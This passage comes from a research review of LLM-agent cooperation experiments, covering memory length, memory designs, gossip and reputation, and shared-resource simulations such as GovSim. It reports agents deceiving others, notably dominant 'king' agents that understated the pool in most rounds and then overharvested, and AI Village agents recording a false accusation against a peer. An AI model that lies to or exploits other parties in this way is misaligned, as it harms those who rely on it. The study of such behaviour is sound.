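| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

In all 18, agents cooperated less with 80 visible rounds than with 2, by 3 to 85 percentage points. Cooperation peaked at between one and five visible rounds in 17 of them, and at one in nine of those, so some of the decline happens while memory is still very short. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it saw one past round, in 50.8% of rounds when it saw two, and in 6.9% when it saw 80.

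The agents usually earned fewer points when cooperation declined. Gemma's average in the trust game fell from 8.59 points a round to 5.19, where full cooperation yields 10 and full defection 4. In the traveler's dilemma, payoffs fell much less than the cooperation rate because Liu and colleagues counted only the highest claim, 5, as cooperation. Qwen's cooperation rate there fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. Its agents had mostly settled on claiming 4, whereas mutual defection yields only 2 points each.

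Results also varied widely between runs. Llama-4-Scout's rate of 45.8% in the public goods game has a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs. The large declines are too consistent across models to be chance, but each individual rate is imprecise.

### What one accidental defection does

Suppose two agents play all-or-none and have always cooperated, until agent A defects by accident in round 100. If both agents see only the last two rounds, each still sees the round 100 mismatch when choosing in rounds 101 and 102, and defects. In round 103 they see only rounds 101 and 102, in which both made the same choice, so they cooperate again. With the usual payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the punishment reduces each agent's total by 4 points.

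If both agents see the last 80 rounds, the slip stays visible until round 180. They defect 80 times, lose 160 points each, and return to cooperation only in round 181. Any new slip before then restarts the 80-round count.

If each agent slips 1% of the time, the chance that exactly one of them slips in a given round is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. The agents are ready to cooperate only if this has not happened in any of the k rounds they can see, which has a probability of 0.98^k, or 96% for two rounds, 82% for ten and 20% for 80. The long punishment that deters deliberate cheating therefore prevents a lot of cooperation when defections are accidental.

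GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell much sooner than this, to 23.4% with ten visible rounds, so its agents must have done more than wait for a slip to leave the record. Liu and colleagues suggest that retaliation leads to more retaliation, because each defection in response to a slip adds another defection to the history, and a language model tends to continue the patterns in its prompt.

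Their sample reasoning traces fit this account. With two visible rounds in the trust game, Gemma decided to cooperate after a defection to break the pattern. With 80, it saw that its partner always defected and planned to keep mirroring that behavior. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B with 20 visible rounds decided to contribute only after both other agents had contributed together. If all three agents follow that rule, none of them will contribute first. These are selected examples, so Liu and colleagues ran five further tests of the cause.

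### Words in the reasoning traces

First, they counted words from two lists in the reasoning traces. One list contained defensive words such as "risk", "betray" and "punish", which they call *paranoia* words, and the other contained cooperative words such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive". The table shows how often words from each list appeared per 1,000 words, averaged over the four games.

| Model | Defensive, 2 rounds | Defensive, 80 rounds | Cooperative, 2 rounds | Cooperative, 80 rounds |
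|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4 | 12.9 | 35.6 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.5 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.2 | 10.7 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 11.5 | 12.3 | 30.4 | 28.3 |

Liu and colleagues write that the decline does not come from rising paranoia, but also that the "Paranoia Ratio" increases with history length. Both are correct, because the ratio divides the number of defensive words by the total number of defensive and cooperative words. Defensive words became slightly rarer in four of the five models, and the ratio rose because cooperative words fell more. The counts therefore do not support their description of long-memory agents as "more defensive" or as "grudge-holders".

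A second count compared forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", with terms about risk and past behavior. At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in the settings where cooperation held up and 34% in those where it declined. But the latter group of terms included "pattern" and "consistently", which a model would naturally use to summarize any long history. When Llama-4-Scout wrote that both players had "consistently" chosen the cooperative claim, the word counted as evidence of backward-looking, defensive reasoning.

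Word counts also cannot separate cause from effect. An agent may defect because it has stopped thinking about the future, or it may write less about cooperating because the agents around it are defecting.

### Training on forward-looking reasoning

To test for a cause, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to reason about the future. They collected traces from six models playing the public goods game and had Llama-3.3-70B score each one for how forward-looking, coherent and specific it was. They then used the best 1,751 to train a small add-on to Mistral-7B, leaving the model's original parameters unchanged.

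With 80 visible rounds, the model's contribution rate in the public goods game rose from 50.3% to 99.9% after training. Cooperation also rose in the three games it had not trained on, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, however, claims still fell lower and lower in 12–25% of runs at some history lengths. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming hardly changed.

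In the public goods game A0 means "contribute", but in the traveler's dilemma it is the lowest claim, and the trained model mostly chose the highest, A3, so it had not just learned to repeat a code. It may still have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead. Liu and colleagues selected the traces by their reasoning, not by the move, but 98% of such traces ended in cooperation. The trained agents also played only copies of themselves, so an agent that always cooperates would have scored just as well. Testing the model against an agent that always defects would help show whether it had learned to look ahead, as would training a second model on cooperative traces that never mention the future.

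### Replacing the history

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the content of the history agents saw but not its length. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Liu and colleagues kept the most recent rounds and replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates, in percent, with those of agents that saw only two real rounds.

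| Model | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 87.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 28.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 3.4 |

All five models cooperated more when 78 invented good rounds preceded the two real ones than when they saw the two real rounds alone. The invented history was as long as the real one, so long prompts were not simply confusing the models. A long record can therefore support cooperation if it is a good one, as it did among Ma and colleagues' students.

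The replacement both removed defections and added cooperation, so a further test in the traveler's dilemma used invented histories that mixed rounds of mutual defection with rounds of mutual cooperation. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3.1% after a mixed one. Mistral-7B's rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. Gemma's fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 94.5%.

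These results show that the content of the history affects the model's behavior, but they don't show how. An agent might take 78 good rounds as evidence that its partner is trustworthy, or it might just continue the pattern. False records are also a dangerous remedy in practice, because they would make a persistent cheat look reliable.

### Partners with unequal memories

If long memory itself makes an agent less cooperative, a long-memory agent should cooperate less than a short-memory agent in the same game. Liu and colleagues paired an agent that could see 2 past rounds with one that could see 80. In the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. For example, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 32.3% of the time with short memory and 4.2% with long memory.

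The short-memory agent was also always the first player, and the trust game gives the two players different payoffs, so some of the gap may come from their roles rather than their memories. The published rates for agents with equal memories do not separate the two roles.

The three-player public goods game avoids this problem, because its payoffs are the same for everyone. When one short-memory agent played with two long-memory agents, the gap between their contribution rates depended on the model. With GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory agent contributed 37.7% of the time and its partners 5.0%. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma, and at most 1 for the two Llama models.

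Liu and colleagues conclude that even one long-memory agent spreads distrust through the group. Mistral-7B's results support this, since its overall contribution rate fell from 76.3% to 61.8%, 56.0% and 50.8% as long-memory agents replaced short-memory ones. Llama-4-Scout's results do not, since its groups contributed 82.6% of the time when all three agents had short memories, 88.7% and 90.1% in the two mixed groups, and 45.8% when all three had long memories. GPT-OSS-20B's groups with only long memories contributed 21.2% of the time in this experiment and 5.2% in the main one, under the same conditions, so small differences between groups are weak evidence of an effect.

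The theoretical paper *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) found that players with more complex strategies often do worse than players with simpler ones, although everyone does best when all players use the complex ones.

### Answering without reasoning

The last test removed the reasoning by telling the models to give only their move. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. Gemma's cooperation rate rose from 35.3% to 100% in the traveler's dilemma, and Mistral-7B's rose from 50.3% to 100% in the public goods game.

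These examples come from a list that gives, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm. Across all 28 settings with 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7. The largest exception to this pattern was Gemma in the public goods game, where it contributed 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

A model that answers without reasoning may also look forgiving only because it repeats a default answer regardless of the history. Without reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B contributed in at least 99% of public goods rounds at every history length, including zero. The two GPT-OSS models cooperated less as the visible history grew, even without written reasoning. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 90.6% with two visible rounds to 1.6% with 80. Both models were trained to reason before they answer, so they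 may have done so despite the instruction not to.

The results for a history of three rounds also look suspicious. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 0% of the time in the public goods game at every history length except three, where it contributed 79.2%. Several other models' rates without reasoning also jump at three rounds, to about the same level as their rates with reasoning. Those runs may have used the wrong prompt. The comparison at 80 rounds does not depend on them, and it supports the conclusion that written reasoning often lowers cooperation when the history is long, though not in every model or game.

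### The ten immune settings

Liu and colleagues call the other ten settings *immune*. Five are in the prisoner's dilemma, where only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B declined. The other five are Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen in the public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout in the traveler's dilemma, and Qwen in the trust game.

An immune setting is defined as one where cooperation stays at 95% or more at every history length, but the published rates do not fit this definition. With no history, cooperation is below 95% in nine of the ten immune settings; the exception is Llama-3.3-70B in the traveler's dilemma, at 96.0%. With one visible round, Llama-4-Scout's agents nearly always claimed 4 in the same game and cooperated only 0.4% of the time. With two or more rounds, every setting meets the threshold except Qwen in the trust game, which fell to 90.2% at ten rounds and returned to 98% or more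 from 20 rounds on.

Whether a model is immune depends on the game. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds but cooperated only 7.3% of the time in the trust game. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model understands the long-term value of cooperation in a particular game. Several cooperative models mention defection in up to about 90% of their traces and still cooperate, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overriding the bad evidence. But a trace can mention defection simply because it is one of the two available moves.

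A simpler explanation is that many of these agents had almost no defections to forgive. In the prisoner's dilemma, the five immune models cooperated in practically every round once they could see any history. Their 80-line records therefore showed almost nothing but cooperation, and a longer memory gave them more reason to continue. Llama-3.3-70B was immune in three games, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game, where the record included defections.

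Qwen's results are better evidence of real tolerance. With 80 rounds visible in the public goods game, it contributed about 98% of the time, so its record included some defections. In one trace it wrote that one or two players had sometimes deviated, then chose to contribute because most rounds had been cooperative.

The mixed invented histories may not have properly tested the other immune models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, which kept cooperating at or near 100% in the traveler's dilemma. Liu and colleagues built these histories to match the mix of moves in earlier play. If they used each model's own play, the two Llama models saw hardly any defections in this test either.

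All these results come from two or three agents playing one fixed game. Experiments in larger worlds, including the Social Particle Swarm, TerraLingua and the Energy Society, have also varied how much agents remember. Agents in these worlds can often leave a bad partner or find a new one, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents had to face the same partners and the same record in every round.

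## What form memory takes: logs, summaries, reputations and inherited advice

In the experiments on history length, a program copied past rounds into the prompt line by line. In larger worlds the record soon becomes too long for the prompt, so designers have to decide what to keep and who may write or read it. The table compares the main designs, only a few of which researchers have tested for their effect on cooperation.

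| Form of memory | Who writes it | What reaches the prompt | Who can read it | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim log | The program | The last rounds, unchanged | The agent itself | Tested directly |
| Scored memory stream, as in Smallville | The program and the model | The highest-scoring memories | The agent itself | Not isolated |
| Short-term and long-term stores | The program and the model | Recent successes and failures, and a self-portrait | The agent itself | Untested |
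| Statistical summary | The program | Averages and the last three steps | The agent itself | Not isolated |
| Notes to oneself | The model | The whole file, condensed when it grows too long | The agent itself | Observed only |
| Chain of past donations | The program | Up to three donations | The next donor | Tested directly |
| Inherited advice | The model | Successful agents' strategies and scores | New agents | Not isolated |
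| Public gossip | Agents that took part | The shared log | Everyone | Tested against no gossip |
| Shared documents | The agents | Whatever an agent looks up | Everyone | Observed only |

### Separate stores for actions and character

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public online world in which tens of thousands of agents study, work, produce goods and trade. Each agent has two memories. The short-term memory lists recent actions that succeeded or failed, with brief reflections, so that the agent can recover faster when the same problem returns. The long-term memory is a written portrait of the agent, with fields for beliefs, values, personality, mood, habits and a diary. This portrait influences which goals the agent pursues, and the model revises it after important experiences, especially social ones.

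The portraits changed a great deal. Fan and colleagues compared versions of the portraits of 13,173 agents, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Consecutive versions scored 0.24 on average, and versions four updates apart scored 0.10. They interpret this as an identity that evolves without being rewritten. But the measure compares sequences of letters, so a low score could mean that the character changed or only that the wording did.

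Nobody knows whether the two stores make agents more cooperative. In the controlled experiments, Fan and colleagues removed parts of the planning system but left the memory intact, and they scored results such as wealth, education and production. The agents buy and sell through an automated exchange that sets prices by a formula, so they can trade without trusting one another.

### Bad memories that count for more

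People tend to remember insults longer than compliments. A course exercise by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* builds this bias into Smallville's agents. It adds a memory's emotional strength, from 0 to 1, as a fourth term in the agents' retrieval score, and multiplies that term by 1.5 if the emotion is negative.

Suppose three memories each score 1.5 on the usual criteria. A neutral one stays at 1.5, praise with an emotional strength of 0.8 rises to 2.3, and an equally strong insult rises to 2.7. The book also describes the bias as a higher importance rating when the memory forms. The higher rating would also make a biased agent reflect more often, since importance ratings trigger reflection.

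The scenario is a café with two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, who have matching personalities and work under a moody manager. Only Dolores has the bias. The book says the bias has measurable effects but leaves students to measure them. A single run could not separate the bias from chance, since the manager might treat one barista worse. The café also doesn't contain a social dilemma. The experiments with invented histories suggest that such a bias would reduce cooperation by filling the prompt with a partner's worst moments, but this remains a prediction.

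*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores an emotion with every memory. Each of its 25 agents also has a current mood, which fades by half every two simulated hours. Language-model judges scored these agents about twice as high as ordinary Smallville agents on emotional continuity, such as still seeming annoyed after an argument. Relationships were mostly mutual and stable. Such ties might support cooperation, but the study measured the quality of conversations, not choices between selfish and cooperative actions.

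### Memory combined with imitation

de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, combine a private memory with imitation of better-paid neighbors. They call the design Coevolutionary Generative Societies. In the main version, 40 agents with about six neighbors each play the prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbors at every one of 50 steps. At step 30, the program resets six agents to pure defection, to see whether the group recovers.

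Each agent has a tendency to cooperate, σ, between 0 and 1. The program keeps a record of the agent's last 20 steps and condenses it into a few averages plus the last three steps in full. The model Llama 3.3 70B reads this summary and recommends a move, a second call to the model criticizes the recommendation, and the program combines the two. After each step, the tendency changes according to

σ(new) = (1 − γ)σ + γ(0.40S + 0.35R + 0.25L),

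where γ is the agent's learning rate, 0.15 on average. The three terms in brackets are targets that pull on σ:

- Social learning: S = Fσₙ + (1 − F)σ, where σₙ is the neighbors' average tendency. The weight F = 1/(1 + e^(−2(πₙ − π))) grows as the neighbors' average payoff πₙ exceeds the agent's own payoff π.
- Reinforcement: R = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8(π/d − 2))), where d is the number of neighbors. A higher payoff per neighbor pulls the agent towards cooperation.
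- Advice: L = β[cm + (1 − c)σ] + (1 − β)σ, where m is 1 if the model recommends cooperating and 0 if not, c is its confidence and β is the agent's trust in it.

Suppose an agent has σ = 0.5 and earns 2.5 points per neighbor. Its neighbors average 0.7 and earn one point more, and the model recommends cooperating with a confidence of 0.7. With a typical trust of 0.35, S is 0.68, R is 0.60 and L is 0.62, so σ rises to 0.52.

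Memory affects this formula only through the advice. In the example, the recommendation makes up 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.7, or about 6%, of the sum in brackets. It has more influence on the agent's next move, where its weight is about 25%.

The reinforcement term also favors cooperation, but oddly, it does so more strongly after successful exploitation than after mutual cooperation. An agent that defects against cooperating neighbors earns 5 points from each, which gives R = 0.92, whereas mutual cooperation gives 0.69.

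Over ten repetitions, final cooperation averaged 0.608 with the full evolutionary rule and 0.596 when only the model's advice changed σ, which is not a significant difference. De Curtò and de Zarzà nevertheless conclude that the rule is essential. The full rule did produce higher peaks and visible reactions to the forced defections, while the advice-only groups settled into a fixed pattern. De Curtò and de Zarzà never removed the memory or changed its length, so the study does not show what memory contributed.

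### How a reputation reaches a stranger

An agent's private memory is little help with a partner it has never met. Strangers can still cooperate through *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those who have helped others, but they need information about how a stranger has behaved. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models would develop indirect reciprocity in a *donor game*.

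Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, the donor gives up any amount and the recipient gets twice that amount. Each agent alternates between the two roles. If all donors give everything, the agents finish with an average of 30,720 units. The average is about 394 if they always give half, about 37 if they always give 20%, and 10 if they give nothing. Differences in generosity therefore produce much larger differences in final wealth.

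Vallinder and Hughes intended that no agent would meet the same partner twice, although 12 agents cannot play 12 rounds without some repeat meetings. The donor's prompt contains its strategy, both agents' resources and a short chain of past donations, but no record of the donor's own earlier meetings. In round 4, for example, the chain might show that recipient A gave 60% of its resources to B in round 3, B gave 50% to C in round 2, and C gave 50% to D in round 1.

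The chain goes beyond A because a small donation can be a fair punishment. If A gave B little, the donor can check whether B had been stingy first. Without that information, any agent that refused to help a miser would look like a miser. Agents might then protect their reputations by helping everyone, which would let misers prosper.

When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain of past donations from three to one, cooperation grew less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and stopped growing with Gemini 1.5 Flash. More history helped here, but it usually hurt in Liu and colleagues' games. One likely reason is that the extra entries put a partner's behavior in context, while a longer log of a repeated game often only adds more defections by the same partner.

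### Advice from the previous generation

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence before the first round. After the game, the six richest agents survive and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, but no account of what happened during play. They are then prompted to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. The experiment ran for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

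Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies grew clearly more cooperative. In published examples of individual strategies, the model's opening donation rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, with detailed rules for giving less to stingy recipients. GPT-4o's opening donation fell from 20% to 6%, and its societies became slightly poorer in all five runs. Cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents increased in some runs before collapsing.

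Cooperation grew in only three of Claude's five runs. First-generation donations averaged 50% to 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity for cooperation to grow, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

It is also unclear how much the inherited advice mattered. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may simply have changed any advice in that direction. Vallinder and Hughes say that testing this would require comparing new agents' strategies against an unchanging population.

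In a second version, donors could also punish, spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Experiments with people have found that such costly punishment can support cooperation. The results again depended on the model:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Change in average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increased |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
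| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell substantially |

Gemini's agents punished so often that they destroyed much of their own wealth. Claude's agents punished only about four times in 7,200 encounters across all five runs. If punishment helped Claude's societies, it must have worked almost entirely as a threat. Any apparent benefit could also be due to chance, since Claude's runs varied widely both with and without punishment.

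### From a program's record to gossip

The donor game's reputations were always accurate, because a program recorded every donation. Independent agents working for different owners might have no such record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agents write this record themselves. After each donation or refusal, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones that show how much it approves or disapproves. Before acting, an agent reads the public log of these messages and its own private memory, so it can compare what others say with its own experience.

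Zhu and colleagues also derive when gossip can support cooperation. Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit to the recipient, and δ the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. Suppose that the gossip is truthful and that donors help everyone except known defectors. An agent that always helps pays c as a donor, receives b as a recipient in the next round, and so on:

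−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

An agent that refuses to help neither gives nor receives anything from then on, so its total is 0. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if δ ≥ c/b, which means δ must be at least 0.5 when the benefit b is twice the cost c. But ignoring the gossip and never helping is also stable if everybody does it, so only an experiment can show what language models will do.

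Gossip consistently increased cooperation across eight models. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. Agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors, and cooperation continued despite some false gossip. Good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the written messages.

Reasoning models cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them and held back when it would not, while ordinary chat models often helped even when they could expect nothing in return. This qualifies the earlier finding that written reasoning tends to reduce cooperation when histories are long, since reasoning can also support cooperation if the agent has a clear incentive to protect its reputation.

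Zhu and colleagues object to the earlier donor game's central record and to its fixed end, which gives self-interested players a reason to defect throughout. The second objection is weaker, because Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how many rounds they would play. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish their work from a 2025 reputation system by Ren and colleagues, which started with some altruistic agents. Zhu's agents are all self-interested, but they receive a ready-made gossip channel. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) examines whether a learning system could discover cooperation through reputation without being told that gossip is valuable.

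### Records that agents write but do not consult

In Zhu and colleagues' design, the program puts the gossip log into every prompt, but agents that have to look up shared records themselves may never do so. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this problem in the AI Village, where 27 agents running on models from several companies work on shared goals for eight hours a day. The agents have their own computers, a group chat, email and shared documents.

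Each agent also keeps a memory file, which the program includes in its prompt. After every 40 actions, the agent decides what to add. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. This can lose details, so the agent repeats work it has already done. A note that an issue "has been resolved" may also survive several summaries after the reasons for doubting it have been lost, and the agent then treats the note as fact.

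The agents write many records to compensate for these weaknesses. But they write onboarding guides without directing newcomers to them, and they rediscover lessons that their own documents already contain. They can search the Village's history but rarely make practical use of it. In the simulated world TerraLingua, written objects likewise helped later agents only when those agents reused them.

Mistaken records can also damage reputations. During a game with secret saboteurs, the agents voted out Claude Code after it had a technical failure. A human administrator told them the next day that the failure had been real, but they let the vote stand. One agent later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

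Kozobarich's examples show that a shared archive is not enough to give agents a shared memory. However, the Village is not a controlled experiment, and its organizers have not compared it with an otherwise identical group that had better records. An experiment on shared memory would need to track which records agents read before they act, as well as which ones they write.

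## Harvesting a shared resource that can run out

A *common-pool resource* is a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, that regrows if its users harvest lightly and collapses if they harvest too much. Overharvesting in one month reduces what everyone can take in the next, whereas the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma stay the same regardless of how the players behaved in earlier rounds. Most research on how language-model agents manage such a stock builds on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

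### The rules and the safe catch

In GovSim's fishing version, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once.
2. The program announces what each agent caught.
3. The agents talk freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

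If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a shared pasture and for factories that pollute a river.

Let h be the stock at the start of a month and x the total catch. The next month starts with 2(h − x) tons, or 100 if that is less. The stock does not shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/2. The agents can therefore take 50 tons in total, or 10 each, every month from a full lake.

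Suppose each takes 15 instead. They catch 75 tons, and the remaining 25 double to 50. What the mistake costs depends on what they do next:

| Catch per agent | Total per agent over 12 months |
|---|---|
| 10 tons every month | 120 tons |
| 15 tons, then nothing for a month, then 10 a month | 115 tons |
| 15 tons, then the new safe share of 5 a month | 70 tons |
| 15 tons, then everything that is left | 25 tons |

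When one agent overfishes, the others bear most of the loss. If it takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each, the next month starts with 80 tons, and everyone's safe share falls from 10 to 8. The greedy agent gains 10 tons at once but then loses 2 a month, so from month 7 it is worse off than if it had held back. Even a selfish agent therefore benefits from restraint if it looks far enough ahead and the others don't take what it leaves.

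### What the 2024 models did

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs of each version. GPT-4o did best and kept the stock from running out for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus managed this in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. The smaller models never did, and most of them emptied the stock in the first month. The agents make their first catch before they can talk, so if everyone starts by taking 20 tons, the stock is gone before any discussion.

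When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion step for the four best models, overuse of the stock rose by 22%. A language model classified 54% of the agents' messages as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and 1% as excuses or punishment. The agents kept the stock from running out mostly by agreeing on quotas, and they rarely made threats.

Piatti and colleagues also tried *universalization*, the moral test of asking "what if everyone did this?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everybody took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. Because the sentence included the safe amount, the improvement could come from the moral question, the number, or both. Separating the two effects would require testing a version without the number.

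Even successful groups were easy to disrupt. In one test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a newcomer joined who was told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate was 33.3%, compared with 53.3% in ordinary runs. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Later models

The 2024 survival rates no longer reflect what models can do. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months in every run. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the universalization sentence and 12 with it.

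However, agents can survive while taking much less than they safely could. GPT-4o's agents caught only 71 tons each of a possible 120, and adding the universalization sentence raised this to 116. They had already survived every run without the sentence, so it helped by showing them how much they could safely take.

Some newer models still manage the lake badly. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026, in a harder version of the lake where every agent must also eat. With plenty of fish and no special rules, GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive in all five runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups destroyed the lake after 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but most of its agents starved while the lake still had fish. A single agent took more than the whole group's safe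 catch, a common failure among the 2024 models, in at most about 1% of harvests. When these groups overfished, the cause was usually several moderately large catches.

### When one agent can take everything

GovSim gives all agents the same rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent more power than the others. Its design follows a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011). Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The money they leave doubles each round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The agents can safely take $60 in total from a full pool, or $15 each. An agent's payoff in a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

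Borah compared four games, none of which had a discussion step. In the first, all four agents choose at the same time and can take at most $30. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit. In the third, a "king" chooses last and may take everything left. In the fourth, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool survived all 12 rounds, with five runs per model and game.

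| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The kings in the table misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less.

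The word "king" might itself have made the models greedier, so Borah reran the third game with two models, using the labels "Agent A" and "Agent D" instead. The results hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's dominant agent took 98.3% of what the others had left and destroyed the pool in all five runs, while GPT-4o's groups all survived.

Human kings in the original experiment took $18.16 on average. In the first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, Llama-3.3-70B's took $60 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. This comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the agents had eleven more rounds of harvests to protect, while the people played only one round.

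### Stated relationships and starting norms

A group's behavior also depends on the relationships described in its members' prompts. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a description of the agents' relationships to every GovSim prompt without changing the rules. The description covered how favorably two agents regard each other, how far they trust each other's statements, or how readily they follow each other's proposals. Each relationship was either strongly positive or strongly negative.

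Four models and three kinds of relationship gave 12 comparisons between all-positive and all-negative groups of three agents. Positive groups managed the lake better in 10 of them, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The other two comparisons both involved Qwen-3-32B. Its positive groups scored higher when the relationships were about mutual regard and lower when they were about following each other's proposals, but the runs varied too much to be sure of either difference.

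Describing relationships as positive helped less when Shen and colleagues compared it with not describing relationships at all. In groups of five, Llama-3.3-70B often improved, GPT-4.1 stayed about the same, and the other two models sometimes got worse. Describing all relationships as neutral also changed the results. In separate debates about factual questions, all-positive groups usually gave fewer correct answers than groups with no stated relationships, and some agreed more often while being right less often. Friendly descriptions seem to make agents more likely to agree, which helps when they need a common quota but hurts when they agree on a wrong answer.

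Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, varied the resource and the agents' starting norms together. The agents aren't told how catches affect later stocks, so they have to learn this from experience. Each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish, consumes a fixed amount, and may pay to punish another agent. It also sees how well others are doing, proposes a rule in words, and votes on everyone's proposals. A run ends after 50 rounds, when the stock collapses, or when the first agent starves.

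If a harvest leaves the lake half full, the fish population then grows by 10% in the scarce setting and 30% in the rich one, compared with 100% in GovSim. Agents start with a norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Gupta and colleagues tested all-altruistic, all-selfish and mixed groups, with ten runs for each of seven models in each setting.

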